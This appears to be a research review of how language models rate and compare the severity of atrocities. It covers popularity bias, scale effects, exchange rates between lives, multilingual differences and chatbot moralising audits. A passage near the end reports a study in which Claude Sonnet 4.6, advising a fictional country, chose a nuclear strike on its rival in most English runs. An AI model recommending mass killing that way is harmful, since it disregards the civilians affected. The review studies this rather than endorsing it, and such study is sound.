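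Most of this evidence comes from open models with no more than 32 billion parameters, usually answering without written reasoning. The newest models that Abdallah and colleagues tested date from 2025, and nobody appears to have published a balanced comparison test of the strongest models of late 2026. Those models should be much better at comparing death tolls they can recall, especially when they reason first. Reasoning helped the Qwen3 models mainly by making them use their numbers more consistently, but overall severity has no single number. A current model might work through deaths, intent and lasting damage before making a judgment, or it might pick the more famous event immediately and then generate reasons for that choice.

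## How a model turns what it knows into a severity rating

People also ask models to judge one atrocity on its own, with prompts such as "rate the severity of the 1965–66 killings in Indonesia from 1 to 10". The model can draw on learned facts, such as the death toll, and on the words that usually accompany the event in its training text. It must then pick a number on a scale whose points nobody has defined. Post-training may affect both the number and the moral language around it.

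No published study appears to have separated these influences on ratings of atrocities. Researchers have measured each of them in other tasks, but applying those findings to severity ratings is conjecture.

| Influence on the rating | What researchers have measured | What is still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled facts | Models recall fewer of the facts they have stored about less popular subjects | A forgotten death toll lowers the rating |
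| Usual wording | Some models' moral ratings barely change when a few new words reverse the meaning | Words such as "horrific" raise the ratings of commemorated events |
| Use of the scale | Ratings of sums of money flatten as the sums grow, and ratings shift with the format of the scale | Ratings of deaths flatten in the same way |
| Post-training | Chatbots built on related models moralise at different rates | The same training changes numerical severity scores |

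### Facts, wording and how they combine

A model can base a high severity rating on the half a million deaths, mass detention and torture in Indonesia if it recalls them. If it recalls only "an anti-communist purge", its rating is a guess that may rest entirely on the tone of that phrase. The guess could be too high or too low, so poor recall should make ratings of obscure events less reliable, but not necessarily lower.

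Some models follow familiar wording even when the facts change. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur on 30 moral scenarios. The models' ratings matched human ratings well on the original scenarios. The researchers then changed a few words in each scenario to shift its meaning. People thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones, but the models largely rated the two as equally moral. People also accepted traps for rats but objected to traps for stray cats, while the models objected to both.

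If a model rates atrocities this way, it may respond to how a passage resembles others about atrocities and give too little weight to the passage's particular facts. It would then rate commemorated events as more severe because speeches and memorials describe them in solemn language. However, all four models are old by the standards of late 2026, and stronger ones may notice such changes much better.

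An overall rating also has to combine several dimensions, such as deaths and intent. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem by testing how ten models judge a person who has done two things. The models first compared people described by a single act, which gave each of 229 acts an Elo score, as used in chess. They then compared people described by two acts. The sum of the two acts' scores explained 73 per cent of the variation in these people's scores.

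The rest was not all noise. One extreme virtue combined with a minor wrong beat two minor virtues by 35 Elo points on average, although the sums were nearly equal. In the Elo formula, a lead of 35 points means winning about 55 per cent of direct comparisons:

1 / (1 + 10^(−35/400)) = 0.55

All ten models gave extra weight to the extreme act. If they combined the features of an atrocity in the same way, an attempt to kill every member of a group would raise the overall rating by more than that feature's weight on its own. The Holocaust and the Rwandan genocide would then receive higher severity ratings for a reason other than fame. But extending the finding to mass killing is a guess, because the contrast that Zhang and colleagues tested most closely involved good deeds by individuals.

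### Why a hundred times the deaths may barely change a rating

People's concern does not grow in proportion to the number of victims. The psychiatrist Robert Lifton coined the term psychic numbing for the lack of emotional response to the mass deaths at Hiroshima. Paul Slovic, one of the psychologists behind the 1978 experiment on causes of death, later applied the idea to genocide and argued that each additional death adds less to people's concern. For example, Lee-Robbins and Adar (2026) write in *Evaluating Affective Objectives* that losing 300,000 lives feels little different from losing 200,000.

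The decline can begin with the second victim. In one experiment that Lee-Robbins and Adar describe, people gave more money when they saw one child, Rokia, than when they saw Rokia and another child, Moussa. In their own experiment, which used videos about a humanitarian crisis, photographs and stories of individuals brought in the largest donations, and a mixture of individual stories and charts brought in the smallest.

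The proportion of lives saved can matter more to people than the number. In a 1997 experiment by Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, students considered aid that would save 4,500 lives in a camp for Rwandan refugees. They valued it more if the camp held 11,000 people than if it held 250,000.

Language models learn from text by people affected by numbing. Commemoration may partly counteract it, because museums and school lessons often tell the stories of individual victims. A corpus could therefore describe a commemorated atrocity through named people and a neglected one mainly through an estimated number of victims. It is unknown whether this difference affects a model's ratings.

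The closest direct evidence on how models' ratings respond to size concerns money. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked nine post-trained models how they would feel about winning or losing between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). They also used earlier data from a tenth model, Llama 3.1 405B, which had received no post-training. They fitted the strength of each rating with a power law:

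rating = β × amount^ρ

The scale factor β is the predicted rating for £1, and the exponent ρ is how fast ratings grow with the amount. An exponent of 1 means that ten times the money gets ten times the rating. When the nine post-trained models rated each amount in a separate prompt, their exponents ranged from 0.01 to 0.37.

| Source of the exponent | ρ | Effect of a tenfold rise in the amount |
|---|---|---|
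| Flattest post-trained model, amounts rated alone | 0.01 | Rating × 1.02 |
| Model without post-training, amounts rated alone | about 0.07 | Rating × 1.17 |
| Steepest post-trained model, amounts rated alone | 0.37 | Rating × 2.3 |
| Usual estimate for people, based on their choices | 0.88 | Rating × 7.6 |
| GPT-5 nano, all amounts rated together | 0.98 | Rating × 9.5 |

At the low end, a model's answers depended mostly on whether it had won or lost, and hardly at all on the amount. The curve was also flat for the model without post-training, which suggests that post-training is not the only cause, although that model was given slightly different prompts.

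Two of the models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, also rated all the amounts in one prompt. Their exponents rose to between 0.87 and 0.98, close to the value of 1 that would give a straight line. When they rated amounts one after another with their earlier ratings in view, the exponents were about 0.34 to 0.56. The same pattern appeared when Marks and Vollberg replaced the sums of money with percentage changes in a share price. These models could clearly tell the amounts apart, but their ratings reflected the differences much more when they had other amounts for comparison.

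The exponents from this experiment cannot simply be applied to death tolls. The experiment used small sums of money that varied only 60-fold, whereas atrocities range from dozens of deaths to millions. The prompts were also about the model's own feelings, while severity ratings concern harm to other people. The effect of seeing several amounts together is more likely to carry over, because it concerns how a model uses a scale. A model might rate Srebrenica and Rwanda almost equally in separate conversations but far apart in a single list.

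*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) offers a more direct clue about how models value lives. It estimated how much models value different outcomes, including saving various numbers of people. The values for lives saved usually fit a logarithmic curve well, on which going from 10 lives to 100 adds as much value as going from 100,000 to a million. The models still preferred saving more people, but each additional life added less value.

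### Does a flat response leave more room for fame?

If deaths have little effect on a rating, other influences may decide which event scores higher. A simple formula shows the possible size of the problem:

rating = k × deaths^ρ × mentions^s

Here s is the effect of corpus frequency, and k is a constant. Suppose s is 0.02, a small value invented for illustration. An event with 100 times as many mentions would then get a rating about 10 per cent higher than an equally deadly one. A less-mentioned event could make up that difference only by having more deaths:

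extra deaths needed = 100^(0.02/ρ)

With an exponent of 0.98 on deaths, a less famous event would need about 1.1 times as many deaths to get the same rating as a more famous one. With 0.37 it would need about 1.3 times as many, and with 0.01 it would need 10,000 times as many. Fame has the same small effect on the rating in all three cases, but it can outweigh a huge difference in deaths when the rating barely rises with deaths.

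This argument assumes that the effect of fame does not level off as the effect of the death toll does. Also, if a model gives every large massacre a 10 on a scale from 1 to 10, fame cannot raise any of those ratings further. Fame is also only one of the factors that could shape ratings when the toll has little effect. The ratings might instead reflect intent or suffering, which would be legitimate. Ratings that barely rise with the death toll are therefore a reason to look for popularity bias, especially among events rated below 10, but they are not evidence of bias by themselves.

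The format of the question can also change ratings. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) had models judge cover letters that reflected different cultural values and varied how the models gave their judgments. Ratings of one letter at a time stayed closer to neutral than comparisons between two letters. Scales of four, five and six points produced different patterns, and asking for reasons before the rating produced the largest single shift. If a model rates Rwanda 9 in one conversation and Indonesia 8 in another, the difference may therefore reflect the format of the questions. It is informative only if the wording, the scale and the instructions about reasoning were the same.

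### Exchange rates between lives

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value people from some countries more than others. They gave a model two outcomes, each saving a certain number of people from a certain country, and had it answer only "A" or "B". They repeated the question with the outcomes in both orders. From many such choices they estimated a value for every outcome, using a model from the psychologist L. L. Thurstone in which each value varies somewhat around an average:

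P(choose x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

The averages are μx and μy, the σ terms measure how much the values vary, and Φ converts the result to a probability. The average for x is much higher than the average for y when a model always picks x, and the two are equal when it picks each half the time.

For each country, they then fitted the logarithmic curve:

value of saving N people = a × ln(N) + b

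An exchange rate is the number of people from one country whose rescue has the same fitted value as the rescue of one person from another. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives equalled one Japanese life. American lives also had a lower value than Chinese lives, which had a lower value than Pakistani lives. Arctotherium's *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated* gives a longer ranking for GPT-4o, with Nigerians first, followed by Pakistanis, Indians, Brazilians, Chinese, Japanese, Italians, French, Germans and Britons. Pirate Wires, which republished the update, reports that in a version of the test that used deaths, GPT-4o's value for Nigerian lives was roughly 20 times its value for American lives.

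American lives ranked below Nigerian and Pakistani lives, even though English-language text surely mentions Americans far more often. Corpus frequency alone would predict almost the reverse, so something else must have outweighed any advantage from familiarity. A model might associate poorer countries with greater need, or assume that an American patient would have received treatment anyway. Post-training against prejudice might also have overcorrected. The experiment does not distinguish these explanations.

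The ratios also look more dramatic than the preferences behind them. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate depends on the gap between their b values divided by a:

exchange rate = e^(gap in b / a)

If the gap is 0.46 (again invented for illustration) and a is 0.6, the rate is about 2 to 1. If a is 0.2, meaning the model responds less to the number of lives, the same gap gives a rate of 10 to 1. A slight preference can therefore produce a large ratio when the model responds weakly to the number of lives.

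Critics have also questioned whether the preferences exist outside the forced choice. *Randomness, Not Representation* repeated the country comparisons with GPT-4o on two scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, some countries again ranked above others. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, the model chose that option for every pair. Critics of the exchange rates can reasonably say that GPT-4o values lives equally and broke ties only because the original prompt forced it to. However, it did not break them at random, so its choices still contain information about its associations.

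The prompt was also ambiguous. The model had to choose which "state of the world" it would prefer, without being told that the people in the other option would die. In a rerun of the released code, adding that information reduced GPT-4o's rate from about 6 American lives per Japanese life to 1.7, so the preference kept its direction but became much weaker.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and found that they still rank countries. The fitted values correctly predicted 89 to 95 per cent of the country choices set aside for testing. Within a single country, saving more people always had a higher value. Among the outcomes that saved the most people, DeepSeek V3.2 ranked Kenya, Ethiopia and the Democratic Republic of Congo highest, while GPT-5.4 mini ranked Indonesia, Bangladesh and Vietnam highest. Among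 outcomes that saved one person, both ranked Russia, Saudi Arabia and Turkmenistan lowest. Writers mention Russia often and Turkmenistan rarely, so the number of mentions explains this list poorly too. The reputation of each country's government might explain it better.

Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether the rankings affected anything else the models did. They had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for imaginary competitions, and told them that a winning entry would fund a particular outcome. Other models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake. Entries written for an outcome the model had ranked highly won 51.2 per cent of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Directly asking for more effort raised the win rate to 76.8 per cent, so the judges could detect better work.

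This result is a reason for caution about severity rankings, because a model forced to choose might consistently pick Rwanda over Indonesia and still write equally serious summaries of both. The exchange-rate prompts also concern saving the lives of anonymous people, whereas a historical atrocity has perpetrators, a date and a literature. If a preference for Congolese over European lives did carry over to severity ratings, it would raise the rating of the atrocities in the Congo Free State, whereas their limited commemoration would predict a lower rating.

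### When chatbots condemn and when they do not

*High-Risk Memories?* (Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova, 2026) audits the moral language that chatbots use about real atrocities. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Google Bard and Bing Chat 74 questions about atrocities against Jews, Poles and Ukrainians in Ukraine during the Second World War. They asked each question in English, Ukrainian and Russian, which produced 666 answers, all from September 2023.

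They compared each answer with a baseline drawn from the work of Western and Ukrainian experts. They also recorded whether the answer moralised, for example by using words like "horrific", stressing the importance of remembering, or calling the event a dark chapter in history.

The chatbots were broadly more accurate about better-known events, but even the best combination of chatbot and language agreed fully with the baseline only about half the time. On general questions about the Holocaust, about 70 per cent of ChatGPT's and Bard's English answers were right. They were usually accurate about Babyn Yar, the ravine in Kyiv where German forces and their helpers shot some 33,000 Jews in September 1941, though ChatGPT put the toll at 30,000 to 60,000. They did worse on the 1941 pogrom in Lviv and the massacre in Liubar, which are less well known. Answers about atrocities against Ukrainians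 were the least accurate, and none of ChatGPT's answers about them in Ukrainian was fully correct.

Moralising followed a different pattern and did not simply increase with an event's fame. Bard and Bing Chat were especially unlikely to moralise when answering general questions about the Holocaust, the most famous of these atrocities. Bard moralised in more than 80 per cent of its English answers about particular massacres of Poles, and ChatGPT did so in all of its English answers about atrocities against Ukrainians. The language of the question also mattered. Bing Chat moralised in over 60 per cent of its Ukrainian answers about anti-Ukrainian atrocities but in none of its English answers to the same questions.

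This is good evidence against a simple rule that better-known events get more condemnation. It is weaker evidence about the effect of fame alone, because the questions differed in kind. Many of the general ones asked how many people died or whether a particular group was responsible, which calls for a factual answer, while a question about one massacre is more likely to prompt a description of violence. Makhortykh and colleagues also collected only one answer per question from each chatbot in each language, and some categories contained few questions, so a figure such as 100 per cent may be based on only a few answers.

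Moral language is also a poor substitute for a severity score. A chatbot might give the Holocaust a 10 without using any adjectives, and call a much smaller massacre "a horrible tragedy" before giving it a 7. The audit did not ask for ratings, so it cannot show whether chatbots use stronger moral language for events they rate as more severe.

Developers' choices seem to have a large effect on moral language. Bing Chat and ChatGPT both used versions of GPT, but ChatGPT moralised in more than half of its English and Russian answers, while Bing Chat did so in 20 to 25 per cent of its answers. Differences between the versions may explain some of this gap, and Microsoft's changes to its product may explain the rest. Bard tended to end its answers with a moral lesson in all three languages, which looks more like a learned format than a fresh judgment of each event.

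### What developers ask their models to do

Developers have since published more about how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behavior. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists some of its rules, which tell models to assume an objective point of view, present perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion, and treat no topic as off limits within certain safety rules.

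The guidance also discourages unwanted moralising. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*, ChatGPT should help someone start a tobacco company without raising ethical questions the user did not ask. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that even when a request is illicit, a model may give neutral facts about the consequences but should not be judgmental or condescending. Current models that follow these rules should add fewer moral lessons than ChatGPT did in 2023, but nobody appears to have repeated the Ukraine audit to check.

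Anthropic trains its model Claude to treat different political viewpoints with equal depth and rigour, partly through character training, which rewards answers that reflect chosen values and traits. The principle comes from *Claude's constitution*, a document that shapes Claude's training, in which the company acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match it. There is also political pressure for even-handedness. In July 2025, a US executive order barred federal agencies from buying AI systems that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas" (Fortune, 2025).

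The effect of these general rules on a question about atrocities depends on how a model applies them. They could reduce the differences between ratings. A model that treats "which was worse?" as a contested moral question may decline to rank, or give every mass killing the same high score. It may also replace strong words with neutral ones, which would remove some of the advantage that commemorated events get from solemn language.

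The same rules could also widen the gap between events' severity ratings. Governments and historians agree that the killing of the Tutsi in Rwanda was genocide, so a model can condemn it without appearing to take sides. But Indonesia's government long justified the killings of 1965–66, and a model that gives opposing viewpoints equal depth might include that justification and make the killings sound less severe. This would confuse political dispute about an event with doubt about the harm. A model could avoid this by presenting the argument over what to call the killings while stating plainly who carried them out and how many people died.

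## How the language of the question and national commemoration change the answer

The language of a question about an atrocity can change which training text most influences a model's answer. A question in Indonesian about the 1965 mass killings in Indonesia should draw more on Indonesian newspapers, schoolbooks and speeches, while the same question in English should draw more on foreign journalism and scholarship. If a model answers differently in two languages, the difference may reflect what speakers of each language write about and commemorate. It may also result from a mistranslated word or from the model being worse at one of the languages.

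### Inventors and national commemoration

Russians honour Alexander Popov as the inventor of radio, while Italians credit Guglielmo Marconi. For *Same question, different history* (2026), Guey, Zhang and colleagues asked eleven models about 21 such disputes over inventions and discoveries, in twelve languages, in June 2026. Some questions were open, such as "Who invented the radio?", and others named two claimants. The researchers put 1,380 prompts to each model five times and analysed 75,896 answers.

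They linked each claimant to the main language of the country most identified with the claim. They then checked for eight kinds of commemoration in that country:

- a national holiday or day of commemoration
- a banknote or coin
- a postage stamp
- a state monument
- an exhibit in a national museum
- a place in the school curriculum
- a named public institution
- an official campaign or statement asserting the claim

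Each marker needed a traceable source and had to honour the person for the disputed invention. Isaac Newton therefore scored 0 in the dispute over calculus despite his fame. The researchers also ranked each claimant's power within the dispute as low, comparable or high, by how much they dominated the written record.

| Claimant, dispute and language | Markers | Named when asked in that language | Named when asked in other languages |
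|---|---|---|---|
| Popov, radio, Russian | 8 | 85% | 48% |
| Bi Sheng, movable type, Chinese | 5 | 98% | 79% |
| Santos-Dumont, aeroplane, Portuguese | 6 | 81% | 66% |
| Choe Yun-ui, movable type, Korean | 0 | 71% | 59% |
| Bürgi, logarithms, German | 0 | 98% | 88% |
| Scheele, oxygen, Swedish | 5 | 86% | 87% |
| Paulescu, insulin, Romanian | 3 | 68% | 69% |
| Wright brothers, aeroplane, English | 8 | 99% | 98% |

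Across all claimants, asking in the claimant's language multiplied the odds that a model named that person by 1.80 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.33 to 2.43), after adjusting for commemoration, power, answer length and the form of the question. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. If models would otherwise name a claimant in half their answers, multiplying the odds by 1.80 raises the share to 64 per cent. If they would already name the claimant in 98 per cent of answers, the share rises only to 99 per cent, which is why language makes almost no difference for the Wright brothers.

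The language effect was stronger for more commemorated claimants. Each additional commemoration marker multiplied the effect by 1.11, so five more markers would make it about 1.7 times as large. The confidence interval for the 1.11 multiplier (1.01 to 1.22) only just excludes 1, the value at which commemoration would make no difference to the language effect.

Guey and colleagues also measured how often answers included a claimant whom the question had already named. Across all claimants, the rank correlation between commemoration and inclusion was 0.25, against 0.47 for power. (A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated.) But among low-power claimants, who were not already famous everywhere, the correlation between commemoration and inclusion was 0.80.

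That correlation is based on only about ten people. The researchers assigned the three power levels themselves rather than counting mentions in a corpus. A heavily commemorated low-power claimant may have more written about them in every language, so the result does not cleanly separate commemoration from corpus frequency.

### Claimants who break the pattern

Choe Yun-ui and Jost Bürgi had no commemoration markers, yet each gained about ten percentage points in their own language. Choe's count is zero partly because of the counting method, since Korea commemorates its early metal type by honouring the *Jikji*, an early printed book, and the city of Cheongju rather than Choe. Bürgi, who was Swiss, has only a little local commemoration, mainly as a clockmaker. Carl Wilhelm Scheele and Nicolae Paulescu had five and three markers but gained nothing in Swedish and Romanian, respectively. Official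 commemoration is therefore neither necessary for a gain nor enough to produce one.

The amount of text about a person in each language might explain the gains better. To test this, Guey and colleagues measured the length of each claimant's Wikipedia article in all twelve languages. Controlling for article length reduced the odds ratio for language only from 1.59 to 1.50, and article length had no clear effect of its own. But article length is a poor measure of how often newspapers, schoolbooks and websites mention someone. Wikipedia editors also translate articles from one language to another, which evens out national differences. The test therefore rules out article length as the explanation, but not corpus frequency.

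The dispute over magnetic resonance imaging served as a control, because all three claimants have English as their associated language and national memory should not favour any of them. Models still named them 2 to 4 points more often in English than in other languages. Gains of that size may therefore have a cause other than national memory, but the gains for Popov and Bi Sheng are far too large to dismiss for this reason.

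A model that names Popov does not necessarily endorse his claim to have invented radio, and mentioning an atrocity is even weaker evidence that a model judges it severe. Countries commemorate inventors to promote them, but Indonesia's official commemoration of 1965 honours the murdered generals rather than the victims of the killings that followed. Asking in Indonesian could therefore make a model more likely to mention the events but also lead it to judge the later killings less severe.

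The odds ratio for language rose to 3.01 in open questions, where the model has to supply the names itself. The language of the question is therefore likely to matter more when someone asks for the worst atrocities of the twentieth century than when someone asks a model to compare Rwanda with Indonesia.

### Airstrikes in the languages of both sides

In many conflicts, the two sides speak different languages and report the same attack differently. In *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) asked GPT-3.5 how many people died in each of 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurds. They selected the strikes at random from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's records and gave the model the date and place of each. They asked each question 50 times in the attacker's language and 50 times in the language of the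 people attacked.

The estimates were 34 ± 11 per cent lower in Hebrew than in Arabic, and 33 ± 12 per cent lower in Turkish than in Kurdish. (The ± figures are standard errors.) The researchers calculated each gap relative to the midpoint of the two estimates:

gap = (Arabic estimate − Hebrew estimate) / ((Arabic estimate + Hebrew estimate) / 2)

If the Arabic answers for one strike averaged 10 deaths, a 34 per cent gap would mean the Hebrew answers averaged about 7.

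GPT-3.5 was also more likely to deny that a strike had happened, or to describe a different event, when asked in the attacker's language. Steinert and Kazenwadel counted 50 such answers in Hebrew compared with 7 in Arabic, and 52 in Turkish compared with none in Kurdish. The averages above exclude these answers. Counting them as zero deaths would widen the gap to more than 50 per cent.

The descriptions also differed by language. When the researchers asked what had happened in each Israeli strike, the Arabic answers mentioned killed children six times as often as the Hebrew ones, while the Hebrew answers used the word "terrorist" more than six times as often as the Arabic ones. These differences are closer to a judgment of severity than the death tolls are, because they concern who the victims were and whether the attack seemed justified.

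To find out where GPT-3.5's death tolls came from, Steinert and Kazenwadel read Arabic news reports from the days after each Israeli strike. The tolls in those reports broadly matched the Uppsala records, but GPT-3.5's estimates were higher in both languages. Its Arabic estimates were the higher of the two, so they were less accurate.

The researchers concluded that the model often failed to connect a little-known strike with its own death toll. It may have given the toll of a better-reported attack or a running total for several attacks. When they asked in Turkish about strikes on Kurdish targets, many answers described 13 Turkish soldiers dead in a cave. This fits their explanation, because the PKK, a Kurdish armed group, killed 13 Turkish captives in a cave in 2021. In most other cases, nobody can tell which attack a number came from, and the model may have guessed a typical toll.

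If the explanation is right, obscurity can make an event seem worse to a model. The attacks that receive the most coverage tend to be the deadliest, so a model that confuses a small massacre with a famous one would overstate the small one's toll. In a direct comparison, popularity bias would have the opposite effect.

News coverage probably explains the denials better than it explains the inflated numbers. In the news database the researchers used, Turkish reports gave a death toll for only one of the 50 Turkish strikes. Differences in the number of speakers are a less likely cause. Estimates were lower in the attacker's language in both conflicts, even though Turkish has far more speakers than Kurdish and Hebrew has far fewer than Arabic.

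GPT-3.5 is now very old, but Steinert and Kazenwadel also ran a simplified version of the test with GPT-4 on ten strikes from each conflict and found gaps in the same direction. GPT-4 denied fewer strikes but also gave fewer exact numbers. No published study appears to have repeated the test on newer models, which may recall the strikes better or may more often decline to give a figure.

### Denialist claims about four atrocities

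*From prosthetic memory to prosthetic denial* (Ulloa, Zucker and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers about four atrocities that differ in how widely people remember them: the Holodomor (the Ukrainian famine of 1932–33), the Holocaust, the Khmer Rouge killings in Cambodia and the Rwandan genocide. Specialists wrote nine yes-or-no questions about each, based on claims that deniers make. One question was whether natural causes had produced the Holodomor. In November 2024, the researchers put the questions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Mixtral 8x22B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, in English and in one other language for each atrocity.

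The models gave 37 wrong answers out of 370. The table breaks these down by language.

| Atrocity | Wrong in English | Wrong in the other language |
|---|---|---|
| Holodomor | 1 of 45 | 1 of 45 (Ukrainian) |
| Holocaust | 2 of 45 | 3 of 45 (German) |
| Rwanda | 5 of 45 | 5 of 45 (French) |
| Cambodia | 2 of 45 | 18 of 55 (Khmer) |

Models made 20 errors about Cambodia and 5 about the Holocaust, but almost the entire difference comes from answers in Khmer. In English, they made two errors about each event. Much of the difference may therefore reflect the models' weak Khmer and not how well the world remembers the event. Mixtral often left its Khmer answers blank or wrote nonsense, such as the single phrase "Angkor Wat". When the researchers repeated the test four months later, eight wrong answers had become correct, and six of those were Mixtral's answers in Khmer.

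Other Khmer answers were coherent but wrong. Llama blamed the genocide on the Vietnamese, whose army in fact overthrew the Khmer Rouge. Ulloa and colleagues recognised this accusation from Cambodian nationalist politics. Khmer-language text may therefore have influenced what the models said as well as how coherently they said it. However, a language's small share of web content does not always lead to poor answers. The models did as well in Ukrainian as in English, although Ukrainian accounts for only 0.44 per cent of web content, compared with 0.12 per cent for Khmer.

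The differences among the other three atrocities depend heavily on individual questions. Eight of the ten Rwandan errors came from one question, about whether an international tribunal had convicted the army officer Théoneste Bagosora of conspiracy to commit genocide. The tribunal convicted him of genocide but not of conspiracy, a distinction that many well-informed people would miss.

Two of the German errors were answers to the question of whether the word "genocide" accurately describes the killing of Europe's Jews. Mixtral and Llama said yes in English and no in German. Ulloa and colleagues suggest that German writers use the term less often for the Holocaust because it can seem inadequate to what happened. The "no" answers, though counted as errors, could therefore reflect the view that the Holocaust was uniquely severe.

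The audit also tested whether models accept false claims, which is a separate question from how bad they judge an event to be. A model can reject every denialist claim about Cambodia and still rate the killings there as less severe than others of similar scale.

### National memory or the wider corpus

Official commemoration is a small part of what people write in a national language, and the rest may matter more. Xia and Gomez-Zara (2026), in *Framing War Across Languages*, studied Wikipedia articles in 20 languages about 2,542 battles in 158 wars since 1900. They translated the articles into English and used software to score how much power, initiative and positive feeling the verbs gave each side. When speakers of a language had taken part in a war, the articles in that language often portrayed the two sides differently. Articles in some languages gave their own side more power and initiative,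 and articles in others gave it less. When speakers of a language had taken no part, the articles were much more alike across languages.

This pattern offers a way to distinguish the effects of national memory from general differences between languages. If models learn it from their training text, their Indonesian answers about 1965 should differ from their French and German answers, which should largely agree with each other. Xia and Gomez-Zara analysed only encyclopedia articles, so this prediction about models is untested.

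The language of the question may also matter less when there is broad agreement about an event. *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (Cocu, Cristia and Dumitran, 2025) reports how 13 models responded to 14 disputed statements in Romanian, Hungarian, Russian and English. The answers agreed almost perfectly across the four languages on whether Ion Antonescu's wartime regime was responsible for Holocaust crimes in Romania. They diverged on questions of national pride, such as whether Transylvania had a mostly Romanian population in 1918, where the Hungarian answers often differed from the consensus.

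By this logic, the language of the question should affect judgments of the 1965 killings in Indonesia more than judgments of the Holocaust. But some of the differences that Cocu and colleagues found were probably noise. When they asked the same question four times in the same language, the models gave the same yes-or-no answer all four times in only 75 to 81 per cent of cases.

### Translation and weaker language ability

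Models often produce a fact in one language but not in another. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with 60,000 facts in 12 languages. It describes models trained mainly on English that contain a great deal of knowledge but often cannot express it reliably in other languages. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) tested four models, including Llama 4 Maverick, and also found that their factual answers were unstable across languages.

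Models' answers vary with the language of the question partly because languages use different names for the same thing. According to *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025), models answer more consistently across languages when they connect those names. Adding the subject's English name to a question in another language substantially improved both accuracy and consistency. Atrocities should be especially prone to such inconsistency, because many of them go by several names. A model may give the correct death toll for the 1965 killings when a question uses an English name, but not when it uses an Indonesian one.

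A chatbot's weaker ability in a language can also change the tone of its answers. ADL, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, tested four chatbots and found that their Persian answers were shorter, less detailed and more often equivocal about antisemitism than their English ones. Chatbots are not always most accurate in the victims' language. In the audit of answers about wartime atrocities in Ukraine, Makhortykh and colleagues found that Bard was least accurate in Russian, but Bing Chat was least accurate in Ukrainian.

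Ability alone does not explain the airstrike results well. *Same violence, different answer* (2026) examined how models respond to women whose partners control them. The Arabic answers identified the control as often as the Hebrew ones, but did less to counter self-blame and support the woman's own choices. If Arabic answers were generally less attentive to victims, they should also have understated the harm of Israeli strikes, but GPT-3.5 gave higher death tolls in Arabic. The comparison is loose because the subjects and models differ, but it suggests that the effect depends on what people write about a topic in each language.

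Models' moral judgments also vary between languages in ways that accurate translation would not eliminate. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) compared models' moral judgments with those of people. Models generally matched people's judgments best in English, even on questions that came from Chinese sources and were scored against Chinese answers. The paper concludes that neither translation nor the original language of the questions fully explains the differences.

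### The language a model reasons in

A model can read a question in one language and reason in another. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) varied the two languages separately for English and Chinese, using everyday moral dilemmas and nine reasoning models. Changing the language of the written reasoning shifted the models' verdicts by 7.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.5 for changing the language of the dilemma. Guey and colleagues could not separate the two effects, because their models nearly always answered in the language of the question.

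*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) connects this effect to the memory of a specific atrocity. In its experiment, models advised a fictional country that could destroy its rival with nuclear weapons without retaliation. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose to launch when its side was already winning, with 30 runs for each combination of languages.

| | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Japanese |
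|---|---|---|
| Prompt in English | 93% | 37% |
| Prompt in Japanese | 80% | 7% |

The prompt did not mention civilians or morality, but the model often brought up the harm to people when it reasoned in Japanese. Touchent suggests that the model had learned associations from Japan's remembrance of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Japanese has a family of words for people and objects that the bombs exposed to radiation, including surviving pianos and streetcars.

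Other results weaken that explanation. No model mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki in its reasoning. In the main experiment, which gave no instruction about the language of reasoning, French reduced Claude Sonnet's launches from 40 per cent to zero in the same scenario, just as Japanese did. Five of the nine models showed no language effect, though four of those chose to launch almost every time in any language, which left little room for one. The experiment shows that language can greatly change a moral decision, but gives much weaker evidence that commemoration causes the change.

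Models' ratings can also differ between languages when national experience has nothing to do with the question. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) compared moral ratings in nine languages, using fifteen scenarios that depended on how well a country's institutions work and nine that did not. Ratings varied between languages about as much in the scenarios that did not depend on institutions as in those that did. A model might therefore rate the 1965 killings as less severe when asked in Indonesian than in English, but this would be weak evidence of national memory if its ratings of unrelated events differed by the same amount.

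## Whether evidence in the prompt changes the judgment

One way to find out whether a model's severity ratings follow evidence is to supply the evidence and ask again. Suppose a model rates the Rwandan genocide 9 and the Indonesian killings 7 when the prompt gives only their names. The user then adds a summary of each event, equal in length and quality, that covers every dimension of severity. If the model had rated Indonesia lower because it recalled little about it, the gap should shrink:

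share of the gap closed = 1 − (gap with evidence / gap without evidence)

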